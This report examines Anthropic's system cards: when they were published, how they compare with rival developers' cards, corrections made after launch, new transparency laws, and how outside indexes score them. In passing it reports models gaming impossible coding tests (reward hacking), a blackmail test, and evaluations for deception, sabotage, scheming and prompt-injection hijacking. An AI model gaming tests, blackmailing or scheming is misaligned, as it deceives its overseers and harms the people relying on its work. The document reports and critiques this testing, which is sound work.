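# How outside reviewers have rated Anthropic's system cards since Claude 3

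## What is a system card, and did Anthropic publish its cards on time?

A system card is a report in which an AI developer explains what one of its models can do, how the developer tested it for danger, and what safeguards it has. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes system cards as technical reports on how developers build, evaluate and deploy their systems. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published them since before Claude 3 came out in March 2024. The early ones were called "model cards", a name Google still uses.

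Anthropic's system cards have grown long, and its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 runs to more than 150 pages. It first covers the training data and the decision to release the model, then reports scores on about twenty capability benchmarks. (Anthropic's previous five cards had no dedicated capabilities section, and the company put such scores in blog posts.) It also describes tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests, whether it answers honestly, and whether hidden instructions on a web page can hijack it while it works. A long alignment assessment checks for deception, flattery and sabotage, and a shorter section covers the model's welfare.

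The final part of that card follows from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's framework for matching safeguards to a model's abilities. The RSP calls for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or could carry out AI research by itself. If a result reaches a set threshold, Anthropic must apply stronger safeguards, which come in tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 and Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3. It had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for helping with weapons, but could not rule it out.

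Anthropic can make such a decision without the public card. The Claude 4 card describes an internal process in which one team tests successive versions of the model and writes a capability report, a second team criticises that report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then settle the ASL. People outside the company learn about this from the card. A card published three weeks after launch is too late for a company that chose its coding assistant on launch day. Until the card appears, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer tested its model and is slow to write up the results or skipped the tests.

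### Anthropic's dates

Most release dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* and its *Release notes* for consumer apps. The dates for Claude 3 and Claude Mythos Preview come from systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*, and *Timeline of Claude* gives the same date for Claude 3. Many cards are dated only by month, and a dash marks an unconfirmed date.

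| Release | Release date | Card's date | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 (Opus, Sonnet) | March 4, 2024 | March 2024 | Full card |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 20, 2024 | June 2024 | Addendum |
| Upgraded 3.5 Sonnet; 3.5 Haiku | October 22, 2024; November 4, 2024 | October 2024 | Addendum |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | February 2025 | Full card |
| Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 | May 2025 | Full card |
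| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2025 | Addendum |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | September 2025 | Full card |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 15, 2025 | October 2025 | Full card |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | November 2025 | Full card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | – | Full card |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 17, 2026 | – | Full card |
| Claude Mythos Preview (by invitation) | April 7, 2026 | – | Full card |
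| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | – | Full card |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | – | Full card |
| Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 | June 9, 2026 | June 9, 2026 | Full card |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 30, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | Full card |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24, 2026 | July 24, 2026 | Full card |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | – | Full card |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22, 2026 | – | Full card |
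| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 28, 2026 | – | Full card |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 7, 2026 | – | Full card |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | – | – |

Every main release has a document of some kind, except possibly Fable 5.2, whose card is unconfirmed, and none is known to have been late. The evidence that they were on time is stronger for some cards than for others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 both have the launch date on the cover. The Opus 4.5 card gives only a month, but its changelog records a correction on November 24, 2025, the day of the launch, so a first version must already have been public. The Claude 4 card's cover also gives only a month. Judging by that alone, the card could have been up to nine days late, but reporters were already writing about its blackmail test on launch day. For the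 later 2026 models, Anthropic (2026) links to the cards from its Transparency Hub, a site of short summaries that gives only the month each model was released.

One document, the October 2024 addendum, came out before a model it covered, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's announcement promised the model for "later this month" (quoted in Willison, 2024), but developers could not use it until November 4.

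Two things count against Anthropic's record of publishing its cards on time. First, the March 2024 card only summarized Claude 3 Opus's dangerous-capability evaluations. The fuller account is in a separate report dated May 2024, about two months after the model became available. Second, Anthropic used addenda, the most important of which is from June 2024.

Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* is eight pages long, with one page on safety. Anthropic said it did not write a new card because the model was "an evolution of the Claude 3 model family". The RSP at the time required the full set of evaluations only after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power, and 3.5 Sonnet fell short of that. Anthropic still tested it on weapons knowledge, hacking challenges and software engineering, and outside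 bodies including the UK's AI Safety Institute examined it before release. The addendum reports that the model stayed below preset "thresholds of concern" in each area, but it does not give the thresholds or the scores.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's resemblance to the earlier Claude 3 models is a weak reason for giving it so short a document. Anthropic reported that it solved 64% of the problems on an internal coding test, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus, previously the company's strongest model. The next full card came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so for eight months the best Claude model on sale had only a supplement to a card about weaker models. The Opus 4.1 addendum of August 2025 is easier to defend, because Anthropic presented that model as an incremental update and the full card it supplements was less than three months old.

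### How rivals compare

Other developers have left much longer gaps. The cases below are the known lapses, so they don't show how often OpenAI, Google or xAI published on time.

| Model | First usable | Card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | August 8, 2024 | 87 days |
| OpenAI, Deep Research | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 days |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | Short card April 16, 2025; detailed report June 27, 2025 | 22 days; 94 days |
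| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None | – |
| xAI, Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days |

OpenAI released GPT-4o five weeks before Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, but didn't publish its full system card until August. Anthropic published a thinner document when it launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was more useful to someone deciding whether to adopt the model in its first month.

Deep Research is an OpenAI tool that browses the web and writes long reports. OpenAI released it first to subscribers on the $200-a-month plan and published the system card on the day it opened the tool to cheaper plans. In effect, OpenAI treated the wider launch as the release that required a card.

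Google made a similar argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro. In April 2025 a Google product head told TechCrunch that the March release was "experimental" and that Google would publish a card once the model was generally available. Anyone could use the experimental version in the meantime. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the safety commitments it signed at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments.

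OpenAI defended its decision by saying that GPT-4.1 needed no system card of its own because it was "not a frontier model". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was among the critics, and called system cards the industry's main tool for transparency about safety testing.

The sharpest complaints about Grok 4 came from staff at xAI's competitors. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch without safety documentation "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI also attacked it publicly. Their employers' rivalry with xAI is a reason for caution, but the documentation was missing. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations. That may be true, but nobody outside could see the results until August 20, six weeks after the launch.

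In all of these replies except xAI's, the company decides what kind of release it has made and uses that to determine whether a card is due. Anthropic applied the same reasoning with its phrase "evolution of the Claude 3 model family", but this led it to publish a short document with the release, while the others published one late or not at all.

### Cards that changed after launch

A card published on launch day can contain errors. Anthropic keeps a changelog at the front of its cards, and two of the entries are substantive corrections.

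The first concerns reward hacking, in which a model games a test instead of doing the task. For the Claude 4 card, Anthropic built coding tasks made impossible by a planted bug or a missing component, and counted how often the model faked a solution. It then repeated the test, also telling the model to write a general solution and report any broken test. The original card listed the cheating rate with that added instruction as 5% for Opus 4 and 10% for Sonnet 4. The corrected figures are 19% and 7%. Anthropic first published them in the Opus 4.1 addendum on August 5, 2025, 75 days after Claude 4 launched, and corrected the original card on September 2.

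The correction reverses the order of the two models, but Anthropic did not update the caption to match. It still describes Opus 4 as the best performer on this test and possibly the easier model to steer, and states that the instruction cut Opus 4's cheating more than ninefold. In the corrected table, Opus 4's rate falls from 51% to 19%, a factor of about 2.7, while Sonnet 4's falls by a factor of about seven. A customer who read the card in June would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model to trust with code, and a careless reader of the revised version still could. These tests are not part of the RSP evaluations, so the ASL decisions did not depend on them.

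The second concerns ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles meant to measure reasoning on unfamiliar problems. The first version of the Opus 4.5 card described training on the benchmark's public training puzzles only. Anthropic acknowledged the same day that it had shuffled the public training and test puzzles together and trained on part of the mixture. The original chart also showed scores on the public test set, which was included in that mixture. Anthropic replaced them with results on a semi-private set that it had not used for training. Readers had the wrong version for hours at most, so the correction was very prompt. On December 5, eleven days after launch, Anthropic made a smaller addition, stating that it had continued to avoid training on the model's written reasoning. This affects how far monitors can rely on that reasoning, so it would have been useful to include at launch.

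Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card on June 11, 2026, two days after launch, because it had changed the safeguards on using the model to develop other frontier language models. Under the new safeguards, such requests go to an Opus model instead.

### Timing becomes a legal duty

Until 2026, publishing a card on time depended on voluntary pledges and company policy. California changed that with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. An earlier press release from Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, had presented the bill as the first requirement of its kind in the United States. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, explains that lawmakers lack evidence about AI risk and companies hold most of it, so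 lawmakers trust companies to manage the risks but require them to disclose the evidence, which government bodies can then check.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year, must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

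Two of the excuses from 2025 would be weaker under these rules. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a developer cannot exempt a model just by calling it "not frontier". Deployment means making the model available to others, and labelling a publicly available model "experimental" probably would not change that. The term "substantially modified" is more open to interpretation. An addendum like the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet might still be lawful if it summarised the risk assessments and their results. The law was in force for every Claude release from Opus 4.6 onwards.

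New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting frontier-AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and its duties are expected to begin on January 1, 2027.

Both breaches of California's SB 53 alleged in 2026 concern OpenAI, and the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made both accusations. A system card existed in each case, but the watchdog said OpenAI had not followed its own safety framework, which SB 53 also makes binding. In February, it argued that OpenAI had released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own rules required for a model with high cyber risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI called the wording of those rules "ambiguous". It read them as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model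 that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

The September complaint is about what a card must contain. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to satisfy SB 53, and in it committed to assessing each new model in four areas, including loss of human control, and assigning a risk tier in each. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. "Once you've set the rules, you have to follow through," Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told them. Each violation of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million.

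OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It pointed to assessments under an older internal system, the Preparedness Framework, and said the newer framework explains how its practices align with regulation. That answer is hard to reconcile with the newer framework, which commits the company to assigning tiers. The older system also has no category for loss of control, so the cards contain no equivalent assessment of that risk.

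## How do the published indexes score Anthropic against other developers?

Several outside groups score AI developers on safety or openness, and system cards are much of what their graders read. Anthropic usually scores higher than OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the scores are harder to interpret than the rankings. In December 2025, one index gave Anthropic an A- for sharing information, while another gave it 46 out of 100 for transparency.

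### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024. The newest edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies. FLI's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from system cards, company policies, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies returned. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains and gave it to a panel of seven experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger.

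Panelists grade the domains closest to their expertise from A to F, using a short description of what each letter requires. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so one panelist can treat external testing as decisive while another focuses mostly on the range of risks covered. FLI averages the grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get a number on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and a C is 2.0.

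The table gives the overall grade and the two domains most relevant to system cards. The other four domains make up two thirds of the overall score and include issues that no system card would fix, such as whistleblowing rules and military contracts.

| Edition | Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ | D+ |
| | OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C | D- |
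| | Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C | D |
| Summer 2025 | Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | A- |
| | OpenAI | C (2.10) | C | B |
| | Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C- | B |
| Winter 2025 | Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | B | A- |
| | OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | B | B |
| | Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C+ | C |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ |
| | OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- |
| | Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | B- |

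FLI's summer 2026 scorecard gives OpenAI a C. The text of the same edition says C+ in one place, but OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for that grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also gives the grade as C.

Small changes in these scores mean very little. OpenAI lost its C+ between the last two editions because its score fell by 0.03. When six reviewers grade a domain, one of them marking a company down by a full letter lowers its overall score by about 0.03. Anthropic's last three scores are also within 0.03 of each other, all slightly below the 2.7 needed for a B-. The ranking is more stable. Anthropic has come first in every edition, although its lead over OpenAI has shrunk from 0.81 points to 0.38.

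The largest change in the table is Anthropic's rise from D+ to A- for Information Sharing in seven months. Much of that rise probably comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) redesigning the domain. *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) called it "Transparency & Communication" and graded companies on lobbying, testimony to policymakers, leaders' statements about catastrophic risk, and their scores in a Stanford transparency index. FLI also took one grade step off companies that chose not to engage with its survey. xAI got a C, ahead of all three companies in the table. It had answered the survey and supported SB 1047, an earlier California AI safety bill, though reviewers criticised it for sharing so little about its risk assessments.

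In the next edition, FLI moved lobbying to another domain and dropped the Stanford score. It added indicators for publishing a model's system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts) and its behaviour rules. When Anthropic got the D+, it had already been publishing a "constitution" for Claude since May 2023 and its system prompts since August 2024.

### What the reviewers take from system cards

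None of the 37 indicators covers when a company publishes its system card. A card published six weeks after launch can earn as much credit as one published on launch day, provided FLI's staff have it before their cut-off. Reviewers may mark a company down for lateness, but the indicators give them no particular reason to.

Anthropic received the highest Risk Assessment grade of any company in the 2024 edition, even though the Claude model included, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had only the eight-page addendum. The grading sheet cites the RSP and a separate evaluations report for Anthropic's dangerous-capability evaluations, so the scores missing from the addendum may not have hurt Anthropic's grade much.

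System cards count mainly as evidence of testing. The six Risk Assessment indicators cover:

- dangerous-capability evaluations
- elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts and number of attempts a developer gives a model so that a test shows its full ability
- human uplift trials, which compare what people can do with and without the model's help
- independent review of the developer's own evaluations
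- testing by outsiders before release
- bug bounties, which pay people for finding flaws

For the summer 2026 edition, FLI's staff summarized the system cards of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in parallel columns. Claude Fable 5 came out six days after the cut-off, so FLI has not yet graded a Claude 5 card.

One entry in the grading sheet records whether the company released the same version of the model that went through its final safety tests. If a developer keeps training after the tests, the results in the card describe a somewhat different model from the one customers use. Anthropic and OpenAI released the tested versions of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final tests but described the changes in its documentation, which is worse than releasing the tested version but much better than changing the model without disclosing it.

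Google's card was also less detailed. It referred readers to a longer safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, the previous model, and FLI's staff took many of the testing details from that report. Reviewers placed Google DeepMind slightly behind the other two for the detail of its reporting, but all three companies received a C+ for Risk Assessment.

Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI first within that tie, so this is the only one of the six domains that Anthropic does not lead. Two reviewers judged OpenAI's coverage of risks the broadest. Another praised Anthropic's tests for autonomous AI research and for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions.

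The grading sheet only partly supports the claim about breadth. It divides the evaluations into five risk areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming and misalignment, and manipulation. Anthropic and Google have entries in all five, while OpenAI has none under manipulation. OpenAI does have more entries within some areas, with nine on biological and chemical risk compared with Anthropic's five. OpenAI's case is stronger on external testers. The sheet lists several for GPT-5.5, including Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and the American and British government institutes, but only the British institute for Opus 4.7.

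Both Anthropic and OpenAI had a B for Risk Assessment in the previous edition. Reviewers in 2026 complained that no company had run a human uplift trial on the model under review, and that almost none had secured a truly independent review of its evaluations. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* had praised Anthropic for running the only biological-risk trials with human participants, but the December 2025 edition listed the lack of such a trial in Anthropic's latest round of testing as a deterioration. Anthropic ran two for Claude Opus 4.6, one of which asked PhD-level experts to work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, but none for Opus 4.7, released ten weeks later. Being assessed on Opus 4.7 rather than Opus 4.6 probably hurt Anthropic's score, since the indicators concern each company's current flagship.

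FLI gave its most direct advice about the system cards in the July 2025 edition, where it told Anthropic to explain in them how each test relates to a specific risk and to state the limits of that reasoning.

### What earns a high mark for Information Sharing

System cards matter much less in this domain, where five of the ten indicators barely separate Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three have submitted reports under the G7's voluntary scheme, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signed the Seoul safety commitments and returned FLI's survey. None of their leaders have endorsed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. FLI organised both the survey and the statement, so two of the ten indicators measure how companies respond to FLI's requests.

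The remaining indicators cover system prompts, behaviour rules, incident reporting, public warnings about extreme risk, and policy engagement. Anthropic was the only one of the nine companies to publish both its system prompts and a detailed account of how its model should behave. OpenAI publishes a behaviour document of about 28,000 words but not its system prompts, and Google DeepMind publishes neither. But Anthropic's published prompts cover only the Claude website and mobile apps, not the developer API, and the blogger Simon Willison found that they leave out the descriptions of the model's tools.

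Anthropic has a written procedure for reporting serious incidents to authorities, while OpenAI told FLI that it has no written requirement to notify any external body. Reviewers described Anthropic's engagement with AI legislation as generally positive and criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53 and then shifting its position on state laws.

These are good reasons to give Anthropic a higher score than its rivals, but they have little to do with whether the Claude cards are complete. None of the ten indicators concerns training data or computing power.

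### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. The indicators cover how a company built its model, what the model can do, and how people use it after release. Because every indicator has equal weight, a grader has much less room for personal judgement than a Future of Life Institute (FLI) panelist does.

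| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Average of all companies | 58 | 40 |

Anthropic's 2024 score is for Claude 3 and its 2025 score is for Claude 4. In 2025, the Stanford team raised the standard for a point, added indicators on new topics, and put more weight on company practices as opposed to the technology alone, so the five-point fall doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic became more secretive. Comparisons with the same year's average are safer. Anthropic was seven points below the average in 2024 and six above it in 2025, partly because the list of companies changed and newcomers such as xAI and Midjourney scored far below the average.

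The researchers also gathered their evidence about Anthropic differently in 2025. The Stanford CRFM team asks each company to write a report addressing the indicators, in which the company can disclose facts it hasn't published elsewhere. Anthropic wrote one in 2024. In 2025, the team compiled the information itself for Anthropic and five other companies, using an AI agent to search for material the researchers had missed. OpenAI and Google wrote their own reports that year.

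Anthropic's lead over them is more impressive in one way, because it scored higher on public documents alone. It might have scored above 46 if it had taken part. But declining to answer researchers' questions is itself a failure of transparency, and customers, like the Stanford team, have only what Anthropic has published.

The Claude 4 card is long but still leaves many of these questions open. It lists the kinds of data Anthropic used for training, including public web pages, third-party data and conversations from users who agreed to it, and explains that Anthropic's web crawler respects websites' instructions not to collect their pages. A transparency index can reward that kind of detail. But the card gives no figure for the computing power used in training, and its passage on Anthropic's carbon footprint gives no emissions figure for the models. The Stanford team has indicators for both,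 which a general description does not meet.

### AI Lab Watch and the AI Transparency Atlas

AI Lab Watch was the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025). He listed actions that AI companies could take to improve safety, grouped them into categories, and recorded what each company had done. He weighted the actions and categories by how important he thought they were. Each percentage score therefore measures a company against what he believed it should be doing, which helps explain why the scores are so low.

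One category in Stein-Perlman's scorecard covered planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety turns out to be hard. In a July 2025 copy, Google DeepMind had 26%, Anthropic 14% and OpenAI 0%. For preparing to protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from the most capable hackers, Stein-Perlman gave them 5%, 3% and 0%. Google DeepMind scored higher than Anthropic in both categories, which it never does in the FLI grades above. These categories cover a company's preparations, so a developer with thinner system cards can still score higher on them.

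In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman said he was happy with the scorecard's structure, which lets readers click on a row or column for details. A commenter, Anders Lindström, liked the breakdown but objected to the percentages as guesswork, and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. His question is fair, and the individual entries are probably more useful than the totals. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so it covers none of the later Claude cards.

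The AI Transparency Atlas, which Mamirov and colleagues published in December 2025, uses almost no human judgement in each individual score. Several language models collect a developer's public documentation and score its completeness by consensus. Safety evaluations make up 25% of the score and critical risks another 20%. Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft scored around 80%, while most developers scored below 60%.

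The method is practical to repeat for every new model, which a review by an expert panel could not be. Its weakness is that a document can address a topic with little substance. A developer can score 80% for completeness even if its tests are poor, as long as it describes them under the right headings.

### Why the scores disagree

Anthropic's A- from FLI and its 46 points from Stanford came out in the same month, and both can be right because the two indexes weigh disclosures differently. If Anthropic published a longer and clearer constitution for Claude, it would improve one of the ten indicators in FLI's Information Sharing domain, and a reviewer who cares about behaviour rules could let it count for much more than a tenth of the grade. In the Stanford index, it could affect only a few points out of 100. If Anthropic continues to keep its training compute secret, it loses no credit in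 FLI's Information Sharing domain, but the Stanford team withholds a point for the compute figure and may withhold others for related facts such as energy use.

The Stanford team found that companies, including Anthropic, were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release. FLI's reviewers also give Anthropic credit for things on which its rivals differ, such as system prompts and support for legislation, so Anthropic can look unusually open in FLI's index and fairly closed in Stanford's. The scores are also hard to compare because FLI grades companies against a written standard, which gave Anthropic an A-, while Stanford counts the criteria each company meets, which gave it a 46.

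xAI is a more extreme case. In December 2025 it had around 80% in the AI Transparency Atlas, 14 points out of 100 in the Stanford index and a D overall from FLI. Anyone quoting just one of those numbers would give a very misleading picture of the company.

Anthropic finished ahead of OpenAI and Google in every FLI edition and in both rounds of the Stanford index discussed here. That agreement is meaningful, but the indexes are not fully independent. FLI used the Stanford score as an indicator in its first edition and has since drawn on AI Lab Watch's records of safety research. The Atlas based its scoring partly on the Stanford index. The graders also rely heavily on what the companies publish. FLI acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and must assume that official reports are truthful, so an error in a system card could affect a company's grade.

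## Do the reported results support the safety conclusions?

To decide whether a model is safe to release, a developer has to infer from its score on a dangerous-capability evaluation what it could do in the real world, such as whether it could help an amateur build a biological weapon. The developer usually tests the model on a task that is necessary for the harm but easier than the whole job, such as spotting an error in a laboratory protocol. If the model fails that task, it probably can't help much with the rest, so the developer considers the capability "ruled out."

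A high score is harder to interpret. Writing for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that even when a model beats experts on biology questions, it may be unclear whether an amateur could use it to make a weapon. Making one also takes physical skill, equipment and materials.

The safety argument also needs a threshold for adding stronger safeguards, and some reason to think that threshold is in the right place. Without a threshold, readers can't tell whether a score of 60% is reassuring.

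Good elicitation matters just as much. A model may score badly because the testers gave it no tools or because it stopped early, and a determined user could fix both problems. The number of attempts also has a large effect. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts.

### The AI Lab Watch critique

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, applied these standards to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in June 2025. He complained that the companies often reported strong-looking results and mostly didn't explain why those results meant their models were safe.

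In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern" for biological weapons and so did not need ASL-3 safeguards. It listed many test results, often with thresholds, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests determined its conclusion. It also noted repeatedly that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, which is poor evidence of safety because Anthropic was treating Opus 4 as possibly dangerous.

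Stein-Perlman called two of the thresholds "absurd", including the one for a trial of how much Claude helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon. Ho and Berg pointed out that people using only the internet scored 25% in that trial, while Anthropic set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times the baseline, or 125%. No model could reach that threshold if scores stop at 100%, and Anthropic did not give the range of possible scores.

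In the cyber section, Anthropic named two sets of network challenges as its key indicators of catastrophic risk but gave scores for only one. For the other, it wrote only that Opus 4 "achieved generally higher performance" than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on all three simulated networks. The older model had already passed two of the three. Readers could infer that Opus 4 did well, but not how well, or why the result still ruled out danger.

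The essay's evidence on elicitation comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which a score of 1 very roughly matches a human expert. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic reported 0.24 for the new model on part of the benchmark and 0.21 for its predecessor, the upgraded 3.5 Sonnet. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, had already obtained 0.51 from that predecessor on the same tasks. METR's score for the predecessor was therefore 0.30 higher than Anthropic's, ten times the 0.03 difference Anthropic reported between the two models.

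Anthropic said that "internal infrastructural differences" made its scores not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman called this obfuscation in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, the post that launched his site AI Safety Claims Analysis. He conceded that METR's way of reporting results was complicated and that he hadn't investigated it, so poor elicitation is the most likely, not a confirmed, explanation for Anthropic's lower score. But Anthropic was using the results to argue that the model could not do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If its own infrastructure might have more than halved the score, Anthropic needed to show that its argument still held.

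Anthropic does not appear to have answered the essay in public. The launch post mentions an Anthropic employee who disagreed about giving models a single attempt on a coding benchmark, though Stein-Perlman admitted he couldn't state the employee's case properly. One attempt reasonably measures what a customer gets, but Anthropic's earlier reasoning seems better for a safety test. Anthropic had planned to allow ten attempts, because a model that passes 10% of the time can probably be improved to pass much more often.

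The other two companies had similar faults:

- **OpenAI, o3.** The model matched or beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI described the remaining one as close to saturation, meaning that scores were nearing the maximum. OpenAI still placed its models only "on the cusp" of helping novices, without explaining what kept them there. In cybersecurity it relied on its models' limited success at professional-level hacking challenges, although Deep Research had solved 70% of them.
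- **Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro.** Google reported six multiple-choice tests on biology and chemistry with no human scores for comparison. Its cyber results were low enough to make the safety claim plausible, but Google did not give the threshold. On its one test of AI research ability, allowing several attempts instead of one raised the score from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

Ho and Berg were more favorable to Anthropic. They counted ten biological-risk evaluations for Opus 4, compared with four for o3, and found more detail on each. They also judged Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3 for Opus 4, because the evidence could not rule out the danger. This is compatible with Stein-Perlman's criticism, since ambiguous evidence supports adding safeguards to Opus 4 but not leaving them off Sonnet 4.

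In the comments under his essay, Stein-Perlman doubted that evaluation results change companies' safeguards much. Opus 4 looks like a counterexample, because its biology results were the main reason Anthropic adopted stricter protections.

### Counting what the reports leave out

Stein-Perlman said he chose his examples of bad elicitation because they were bad. In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti tried a more systematic approach in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They compared the o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports with STREAM, a checklist of what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological benchmarks. For Gemini, they used the detailed report from late June, which came out after Stein-Perlman's essay.

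Two of the three researchers independently checked most of the tests, marking each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. Because time was short, only one researcher did the initial reading of the Gemini report. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote when needed, and invited each company's safety team to comment. The table gives the best-documented test in each report.

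| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and weapons-knowledge tests | 5 of 19 | 26% |

OpenAI's lead over Anthropic means little. Both companies met 11 criteria, and the percentages differ only because three more criteria applied to Anthropic's test. OpenAI's reporting was also uneven, with 8 of 22 criteria met (36%) on its long-form biology questions. The gap between Google and the other two companies is more substantial.

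Even the 55% figure overstates how well the reports did, because it counts partly satisfied criteria the same as fully satisfied ones. Across all three reports, only eight criteria were fully satisfied for any test. Seven were not met at all, including example questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what results would have overturned the company's conclusion. Anthropic came closer than the others on that last point by publishing thresholds for individual tests, but Reed and colleagues wanted it to explain how those thresholds combine into an overall conclusion.

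Some missing details change how a result looks. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the researchers added expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

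In Anthropic's case, the researchers singled out a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge. The card gives no sample question, so readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.

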